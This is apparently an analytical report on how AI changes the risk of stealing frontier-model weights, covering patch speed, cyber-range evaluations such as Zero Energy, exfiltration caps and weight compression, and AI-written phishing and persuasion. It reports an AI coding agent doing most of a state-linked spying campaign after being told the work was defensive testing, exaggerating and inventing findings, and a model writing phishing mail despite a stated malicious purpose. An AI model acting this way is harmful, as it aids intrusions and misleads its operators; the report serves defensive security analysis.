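When attackers exploit a flaw, they start within a week of its disclosure 71% of the time, according to the security firm Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026). A company that installs patches once a month will fix most of these flaws only after attackers have started using them.

Attackers moved even faster in a recent case. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free system for managing medical records, in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reported that attackers began using five newly catalogued flaws against the decoys within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. Baines did not attribute the speed to AI, but the case shows how little time a defender may have. None of the flaws appeared in the US government's list of exploited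 vulnerabilities, so a company that waited for that list would have had no warning from it.

Few companies can install every patch at once. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritizing them by evidence of exploitation, exposure to attackers and the harm a break-in would do, rather than by severity scores alone. This is sensible, but an attacker who can turn a new patch into an exploit within a day may act before there is any evidence of exploitation.

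### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can search their software with the same models, and sometimes get access to them before attackers do. Once they fix a flaw, nobody can use it against an updated system. This could hurt even the strongest attackers, such as states, which benefit from stockpiling zero-days that stay secret for years. If defenders' AI finds the same flaws sooner, those stockpiles lose value faster. Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years* describes research on more than 200 zero-days, which went an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure.

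But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, shows how slow this can be. It gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source maintainers itself and lists them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent of the combined total had a recorded fix.

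The gap between findings and fixes was growing. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. By November, there were 37,966 findings but only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

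Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no outsider has checked, so comparing the 217 fixes with all of them would be unfair. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reported that external reviewers had examined 6,376 of the findings and confirmed about 94 percent of those. The ledger also leaves out some of the programme's successes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without appearing in it.

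EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later, somewhat better figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. That still leaves about seven in eight flaws without a confirmed patch. The early-November ledger also listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed, so the higher number of patches may partly reflect a different way of counting.

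Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The window is how long maintainers have before Anthropic may publish a flaw's details. Shortening it makes sense if attackers can soon find the same flaw, and it puts pressure on maintainers to act. But if the details come out before a patch is ready, attackers can exploit the flaw without having to find it themselves.

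### Why a fast laboratory gains more than the average company

A company benefits most from AI-assisted searches for flaws if it can quickly install the resulting patches and has little software that outsiders can reach. If an average company has 200 exposed programs, each with one newly disclosed flaw a year, and takes 30 days to install a patch, it has about 16 known flaws open to attack on a typical day. A laboratory with 20 such programs that installs patches within two days has no known flaws open to attack on most days.

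Now suppose AI doubles the number of flaws that defenders find and disclose. The average company then has about 33 known, unpatched flaws on a typical day, while the laboratory still usually has none. Both end up with better software, but the company is at greater risk until it installs the patches. These numbers are invented and leave out the time before a patch exists, but the difference is realistic for companies that take weeks to update.

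A well-funded AI developer can also run its newest model on its own private code before outsiders have anything as good, and its engineers can change that code without waiting for a volunteer. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes. That suggests it can fix flaws on a large scale, but it also means there was a lot to fix, and the number doesn't show how many of these issues could have helped a thief.

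Exposing less software may matter even more than patching quickly, because defenders can't patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about. RAND makes reducing exposure the main theme of security level 3. At level 4, it recommends exposing so little that specialists can check all the critical parts thoroughly. AI makes such checking cheaper, but a large, constantly changing system may acquire new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones.

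An AI developer can reduce its attack surface only so far, because customers need to reach its models over the internet and researchers want to change the machine-learning software often. RAND therefore also recommends independent layers of security, two at level 3 and four at level 4. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If AI raises the chance per layer to 60 percent, the total rises to about 13 percent. That is still far lower than the 60 percent chance of getting through a single layer, but it is about 80 times higher than before. The layers provide less protection than this if the same flaw or skill gets the attacker through several of them.

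### How exposed the route is

AI greatly helps attackers exploit software flaws, especially lone professionals and criminal groups. On RAND's scale, scores for using zero-days at scale have probably risen most since 2024. A criminal group that scored 2 then might score 3 or 4 today against an average company, because AI supplies the expert labor it lacked. A lone professional's score for single zero-days has probably risen from 2 to at least 3. These are guesses based on tests and incidents, not new expert scores.

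The scores for exploiting known flaws had less room to rise, but AI has probably had more effect on real attacks here, because it helps attackers exploit these flaws before slow companies install patches. Flaws in the machine-learning stack have probably become easier to find at about the same rate as other zero-days, though there is less direct evidence about them. Top state attackers already scored 5 on all five routes, so AI mainly lets them attack faster and more often, except against developers with much stronger defences than RAND assumed.

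Attackers still have to make an exploit work on the real target, which may differ from any copy they can practise on. Failed attempts can alert the security team. Fake exploits written by AI can also waste an attacker's time. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, found that these now commonly appear online after a major flaw becomes public. His team most often rejected supposed exploits because they contained no exploit code.

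A working exploit may also need something an attacker can't get by searching code, such as the valid password in the case Google found. And the exploit gives access only to the machine or account the flaw affects, which at a well-run laboratory probably can't reach the weights.

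## Moving through a network and copying the weights out

An intruder who has broken into one machine or account still has to reach the weights and copy them out without anyone noticing in time to stop it. AI got much better at moving through networks during 2026. It helps less with copying, because file size and connection speed limit how fast the weights can be copied, and extra labour can't change that.

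### From one machine to the weights

An intruder who has taken over an office worker's laptop might first gain administrator rights on it (privilege escalation), then look for a login or a trusted connection that leads to a server. Moving from machine to machine like this is called lateral movement. The researchers may keep the weights in a separate part of the network that accepts connections from only a few machines, and the server may be outside it. Each move to another machine or part of the network may require another weakness, such as a software flaw, a wrong setting or a password that someone left in a file.

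RAND scored three routes that belong to this stage.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating access from an initial foothold | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding a less protected copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In 2024, a criminal syndicate could already escalate its access at an average company more than 80 percent of the time, so AI could help mainly amateurs and lone professionals.

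Misconfiguration is unusual because even the strongest states score only 3, probably because somebody at the target has to have made a mistake, and no amount of skill guarantees that. However, AI can find mistakes that people have overlooked. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to search a test version of its own research platform and found a previously unknown misconfiguration that let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI is more careful about security than most organisations, so an average company probably has more mistakes of this kind. AISI could also fix the problem before anyone exploited it, and any company with access to good models can do the same.

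A less protected copy might be a backup, or a version that a researcher saved for an experiment and forgot. Finding one takes a patient search through file systems and internal documents, a task well suited to AI. A company can close this route by keeping every copy on dedicated devices, as RAND recommends from security level 3 upward, but it has to know where all the copies are.

### Why long chains used to fail

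An intruder must succeed at every step of an attack. If an attack has ten steps and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole attack works about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If each step works 98 percent of the time, the whole attack works about 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰). A modest improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works.

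Second attempts have a similar effect. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of completing each step and can try each one twice, the chance rises to 96 percent per step and about 66 percent for all ten. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first and that nobody notices the first failure.

The risk of detection also compounds with each step, which helps the defender. If each step has a 5 percent chance of alerting somebody who then stops the attack, an attacker who never makes a mistake still completes ten steps only 60 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent per step, the figure falls to 11 percent. An AI that is very reliable but easy to spot may therefore do well in a test without defenders but badly against a company that watches its network.

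### Cyber ranges from March to July 2026

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for the purpose, to measure how well models carry out long attacks. Early in 2026, models could complete only part of such an attack. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 per attempt, up from almost no progress eighteen months earlier. None of them finished the attack, and they did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

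In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

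Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the April version's success rate. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, though it got stuck in the section with ordinary office computers rather than the industrial controls.

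If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model would have to succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time to finish 3 runs in 10, and about 98 percent of the time to finish 6 in 10. These figures are rough, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but they show that a small improvement per step can double a model's success rate.

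By July, an open-weight model could also complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, succeeded once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. But Kimi K3 came out less than four months after Mythos Preview, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

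The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the test could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range

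AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research networks. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberate route to compromise.

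The models had to gain administrative control of the research network's Windows systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
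| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. RAND's amateur attacker has a budget of $1,000, enough for five attempts even at the median cost. When RAND published its scores, a comparable effort would have required several experienced people.

AISI gave the models only the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. The results fit OpenAI's rating of both models. OpenAI considers a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target given only a general goal.

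Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports an improvement, with the average success rate on a set of multi-step attack scenarios rising from 27 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. This increase is smaller than the jump from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy. A larger jump would be expected on a long chain of steps if one model was slightly too unreliable to finish it and the next was reliable enough.

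Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not get either model to do the same just by asking. The network's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI investigated alerts or responded to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

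A misconfigured router in the range also gave the models more access than AISI had intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

Zero Energy also differs from the networks where companies keep weights. It is small and entirely on-premises, with no cloud services or real users. An AI developer's network is much larger and changes constantly, which could give an intruder more mistakes to exploit but also more places to get lost. Security staff probably watch it around the clock. A test with responders would be more informative than one with even more hardened machines.

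Performance also depends on the software around a model, often called a harness. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. But *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. AISI likewise expects that better software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on its Zero Energy results. Ranking models without a harness may therefore understate what an attacker can do with a weaker model.

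### AI-run intrusions outside the laboratory

The first publicly reported attack campaign that was largely autonomous came before any of these range results. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including finding flaws, collecting logins, moving through networks and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at a few decision points.

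The group succeeded against only a few of its targets. It had told the model that the work was defensive security testing, and most of its tools were open source. The model exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. These errors are especially damaging in a long chain of steps, because a made-up password early on can waste all the work that follows.

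Most people Anthropic caught using Claude for hacking around that time did not run attacks this way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted each user's requests into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
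|---|---|
| Building malicious software and other tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most users wanted help with preparation and few with decisions inside a live network, but this was starting to change. In the second half of the period, requests to build tools fell by 12 percent, while requests to look up accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9 percent and requests to automate exfiltration rose by 6.2 percent. Users with low or moderate skill were among those who began asking for help with live operations.

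Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, and the share of accounts rated medium or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the year. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score reflects both the harm and how much the model contributed, and it doesn't predict whether an attack would work, so it is a better guide to how people use AI than to the damage they do.

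The spying group scored the maximum of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person. This suggests that the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of how far they can get.

The sample probably understates how serious the situation is now. It covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it leaves out anyone using an open-weight model. It also ends in March 2026, before Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones.

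More recent reports suggest that autonomous attacks have become common. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that security testers had written to automate their own work. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

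The NCSC found these attacks fast, thorough and cheap to run at scale, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect. It warned that future versions may be quieter. For now, noise is probably a serious problem for anyone trying to steal weights, since the thief may have to stay in the network undetected for days or weeks.

### Whether AI needs an existing gap

Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August 2026 that AI helps attackers exploit existing gaps at a larger scale but does not yet create access where an organisation's basic security is sound. The campaigns they reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates, default passwords and exposed services. The NCSC's November findings support their argument. The NCSC saw attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and it thought good ordinary practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

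Other evidence in their article counts somewhat against the argument. They mention Anthropic's report that an advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Installing every update doesn't protect a company from zero-days, so sound basic security may not be enough.

Zero Energy is a more direct test, and its results count against the argument as applied to the best models. The network followed many recommended practices, its designers planted no route, and two models took it over every time they completed a run. The router mistake was an existing gap, and the missing credential protection may have been one too. But the router mistake only let the models reach the hardened services, which they still had to defeat. If any successful attack counts as proof that a gap existed, the argument can never be wrong, and it doesn't help a defender decide how much security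 is enough.

The argument still describes most real attacks well. Criminals have little reason to spend effort on a hardened network while so many weak ones are available. The developer of a leading model can't rely on this, because an attacker who wants its weights can't get them from an easier target.

On RAND's scale, a lone professional's score for escalating access at an average company has probably risen from 3 to 4 or 5, and an amateur's from 2 to at least 3, provided they can get a capable model that doesn't refuse the task. Scores for finding less protected copies of the weights have probably risen less, because AI can't help an attacker find a copy that doesn't exist. These are guesses based on tests in which no defenders responded to the attack. The rise could be much smaller against a company with a good response team.

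### Getting terabytes through the door

Administrative control of a network is not the same as possession of the weights. The goal in Zero Energy was narrow, and a model could achieve it without moving a large file. A thief has to send terabytes out of the company, and the minimum time this takes is simple to calculate:

time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

Copying out two terabytes (16 trillion bits) of weights takes about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, per second. If the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, it takes 200 days.

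A thousand extra specialists or AI agents would not shorten those 200 days. The thief has to shrink the file, find another way out or remain undetected for longer. AI might help with each of these, for example by finding a connection that the cap doesn't cover. If the network's administrators can change the cap, an intruder who gains their permissions may remove it. The cap is therefore much stronger if separate equipment enforces it and reaching that equipment would require a separate attack.

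A cap works partly by giving the company time to notice the transfer, so slowing the thief down is of little use if the company isn't monitoring for one. Suppose the company has a 1 percent chance of noticing the transfer each day. A 200-day transfer then has about a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finishing unnoticed, compared with 99 percent for a one-day transfer.

### Compression weakens a cap

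*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) showed that a thief may not have to move the whole file. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training, which allows much stronger compression. The paper estimates that a file could shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, cutting the time a theft takes from months to days.

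A factor of 16 would shorten the 200-day transfer in the earlier example to 12.5 days. If the daily chance of detection stayed at 1 percent, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 13 percent to about 88 percent.

The evidence for such large compression factors comes from small models. Brown and colleagues got their best result by compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, a factor of about 14 if the original used 16 bits. After retraining, the compressed model scored 54.9 percent on a general-knowledge test, against 56.5 percent for the original. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at the strongest compression they tried, though they also retrained it far less. The estimate of 100 or more is based on how accurately they could reconstruct the numbers in a larger model, and they did not test how well that model worked afterwards.

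They found signs that larger models are easier to compress. If that holds for the largest models, a cap gives much less protection than the file size suggests. A cautious company should set its cap as if the file were at least ten times smaller. In the example, that means 1 gigabyte a day instead of 10.

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves to make theft harder.

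| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compression | Extra training makes the weights less regular, so they shrink less | A gain of only 3 to 10 percent |
| Moving target | The company regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so pieces copied at different times don't fit together | A capable thief can undo part of the rearrangement, but recovering a whole model seems much harder |
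| Forensic watermark | Each copy carries a hidden mark of when and where the company made it | Cheap, and the mark survived ordinary retraining |

They consider the watermark the most attractive of the three. It can't prevent a theft, but it could show that a model in somebody else's hands is a stolen copy and help the company trace the leak. That would be valuable in a field with no publicly confirmed thefts. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it, and the company may never be able to check for it if the thief keeps the model private.

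The paper also recommends defences around the weights, including closer monitoring and strict limits on uploads. Upload limits are among the simplest and most effective, but they must leave room for the answers sent to customers. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who reads ten pages of generated text a day receives about 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 terabytes of text a day, more than the whole file in the earlier example. A single cap for the entire service would therefore be useless, so the company has to set one for each group of machines that holds a copy of the weights.

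Pictures, speech and video make it much harder to cap the data leaving the machines that hold the language model's weights. A user who also receives one image and half an hour of generated speech a day gets about a thousand times as much data as one who only reads text. If the same machines send all of it, the cap has to be about a thousand times higher. Brown and colleagues suggest producing speech and images on separate machines, so that the machines with the language model only have to send out text.

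## Phishing and stolen credentials

An attacker who has an employee's login often doesn't need a software flaw, and some exploits work only for someone who already has a login. Attackers get logins by tricking the owner, finding an exposed password, or guessing it. AI helps most with tricking people, which takes a lot of research and writing.

### What a targeted deception takes

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving away a login or opening something harmful. Most phishing emails are identical for every recipient. In spear phishing, the attacker writes to one person, and so has to find out what that person does, invent a believable reason for writing, pick a plausible moment and deal with any reply.

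AI can research a target and write a personalised phishing email at almost no cost. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only the email addresses of university staff. Their software searched the web for each address, summarised what it found about the person, chose a suitable false sender and wrote an email. This took about 45 seconds and cost about 3 cents per person. A senior researcher doing the same work by hand took seven minutes per person.

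The software used small models on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI company could have refused the requests or closed an account. AI companies' models also don't reliably refuse such requests. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes an email that Meta's AI wrote without any warning, although the prompt stated the malicious purpose. In that study, elderly volunteers were sent the email, and some of them clicked.

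Timing a phishing message is harder to automate. A conference programme may show when an engineer is travelling, but an outsider can't learn from the web that the engineer is waiting for a particular file from a colleague.

Following up with a target is mostly conversation, which suits AI well. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance scam operations in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by text message. Some of these operations already use language models for part of the work.

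### Where attackers already stood

Nevo and colleagues scored three routes that depend on getting hold of a login.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In 2024 a criminal syndicate could already use deception to advance an attack on an average company more than 80 percent of the time, so AI can hardly raise its success rate there. Attackers with few resources also did well. Nevo and colleagues cite Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and used spear phishing and similar tricks to get sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung.

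AI therefore helps weak attackers most. It also lets any attacker target many more people, and it may offset some of the effect of staff training. The model of AI misuse by Murray and colleagues partly supports this. In that model, getting into a network was one of the three attack stages where AI helped most, and amateur phishing was among the scenarios where the number of attacks grew most.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

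Early AI-written phishing emails worked, but not as well as those written by experts. In a trial with 112 participants that Czybik and colleagues summarise, up to 44 percent of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with up to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques.

By 2024, AI phishing emails had matched those by human experts in at least one small trial. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) divided 101 people into four groups. Among those who got ordinary phishing emails, 12 percent clicked, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated emails and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked. With about 25 people per group, only the difference between the ordinary emails and the other three kinds means much. The published version,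 *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports that 88 percent of the AI's profiles of its targets were accurate and estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

The trial by Czybik and colleagues was far larger, covering 7,741 university employees.

| Type of email | Emails sent | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
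| Personalised, by hand | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 4.1% |

These employees had regular phishing training, and the university had warned them that a test was coming. In two generic campaigns there in 2024, 5.3 and 7.0 percent of recipients clicked, so training may have made staff better at spotting standard emails, but it evidently protected them less against personalised ones. The university's spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 study emails that the researchers exposed to it.

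However, the paper's claim that personalisation almost triples the click rate is too strong. Personalised emails went only to staff with some public information online, while most generic emails went to staff with none. Among staff with public information, about 6 percent of those sent generic emails clicked, so personalisation raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7.

More information about a target didn't make the AI's emails more convincing. Only 6.3 percent of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with more than 12 percent of the others. The models tended to lose the telling details when they paraphrased long profiles, but people with a large public presence may also be more careful. So a well-known AI researcher isn't necessarily an easy target for this kind of automated attack.

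The emails written by hand did more than twice as well as the AI's, but each click took about half an hour of expert work, while each click on an AI email cost about 30 cents. An attacker who needs to trick one particular engineer would probably still want an expert involved, but one who could use any employee could rely on software alone. The gap in quality may also be smaller now, because the trial used fairly small models, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a side test.

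In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make a message convincing. They showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails containing increasing amounts of information about their jobs. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9 percent when the email mentioned only the workplace to 43.0 percent when it also mentioned the person's role, a coworker and a shared project. The participants knew the emails were fake, so these figures don't predict real clicks, but the comparison between levels of detail is still useful.

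Among participants who said they wouldn't click, the share who would report the email fell from 37 to 28 percent as the detail increased, and more said they would just delete it. That hurts security teams, which may need a report from one person to protect everyone else. Participants recognized some emails as phishing because they contained mistakes, such as mentioning lesson plans to someone who doesn't write any, or because they were about something colleagues would normally discuss in a chat.

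Low click rates are less reassuring when an attacker can afford to email everyone. Suppose training has cut the chance of an employee falling for a convincing phishing email to 1 percent. An attacker who sends 200 tailored emails, for about $6, still has an 87 percent chance of fooling at least one person if nobody raises the alarm. If only 20 employees have logins that lead towards the weights, the chance of fooling at least one of them is 18 percent. This is a good reason to follow RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access.

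On RAND's scale, AI has probably raised an amateur's score for social engineering at an average company from 3 to 4, and a lone professional's from 4 to 5. These are guesses, because the trials measured clicks, which are only the first step in a break-in.

### From changing opinions to deceiving an engineer

An attacker can answer a target's doubts in a conversation, but gets only one chance with a single email. The best evidence on AI in conversation comes from a study by AISI and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with an AI or a human and weren't told which.

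On political questions, the AI shifted people's views by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had prepared, and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

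The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An AI impersonating a colleague has to accept similar limits, because instant 300-word replies to every message would seem odd.

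But matching some of the world's best debaters is still a large gain for an amateur, who can also run many such conversations at once. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months, but that hardly matters to an attacker who needs one login.

The results apply only partly to an engineer at an AI company. The participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger, and changing their minds cost them at most £1. An engineer may have no reason to keep talking, can check a request with colleagues and could lose their job for granting it. But an attacker who successfully poses as a trusted colleague might get what they ask for without having to win an argument.

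Gressel and colleagues came closer to this situation. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI. Participants reported more trust in the AI, and 46 percent did what it asked, compared with 18 percent for the human. That difference is about six people, so it is weak evidence that AI is better than a person at getting people to comply. The study more strongly supports the claim that AI can keep up a false friendship for a week.

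### Voices, video calls and help desks

AI-generated speech lets an attacker use the phone when an email would look out of place. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 listeners, half with human voices and half with AI voices. The listeners identified 37.5 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The study used only two speakers of each kind, so the exact figure means little, but the listeners couldn't tell the difference.

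All the voices belonged to strangers. Fooling someone with an imitation of a colleague they speak to every day is probably harder, but it has worked at least once. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call with what seemed to be the finance chief and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake.

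Help desks are an easier target, because their staff talk to strangers all day and are there to help people get back into their accounts. A caller may need only a plausible voice and a few facts about the employee they are impersonating. Clorox, an American manufacturer, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, had reset passwords for an impostor in 2023 without checking who was calling. Cognizant denies responsibility. Such a call doesn't require AI, but AI makes it possible for someone who lacks the nerve, the accent or the language.

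When a caller claims to be an employee, a company can protect itself by hanging up and calling the employee back on a number it already has. This works however good the imitation is, unless the attacker has also taken over that number. Nevo and colleagues mention a criminal ring that stole $400 million in cryptocurrency by taking over its victims' phone numbers.

### Exposed and guessed passwords

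Many logins are easy to find. In one survey that Nevo and colleagues cite, 57 percent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes and 62 percent shared them by text message or email. Programmers also accidentally leave passwords in published code.

AI adds little to the search for easily recognizable passwords in public code, since simple programs already scan for them. It may help more with working out which system a password opens, or with reading thousands of internal messages after a break-in. The break-in by OpenAI's own test agents shows that AI can collect credentials after getting in.

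Password cracking depends on computing power and on how predictable the password is. About 6 percent of passwords are among the 1,000 most common, and 54 percent are among the 10 million most common. An attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can quickly test 10 million guesses against it. AI may improve guesses at passwords that people made up themselves, such as a pet's name combined with a birthday.

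AI can't narrow down the possibilities for a random password. Twelve random letters and digits allow 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, combinations, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 100 years. AI has probably changed password guessing less than the other two routes.

### What hardware login keys stop

Most companies use two-factor authentication, often with a code from a phone. A fake login page can defeat this, because an employee who types in a password will probably type in the code as well. According to Nevo and colleagues, criminals could rent a service that defeats such checks for $400 a month. The intruder who broke into Uber in 2022 got past an authentication app by deceiving its user.

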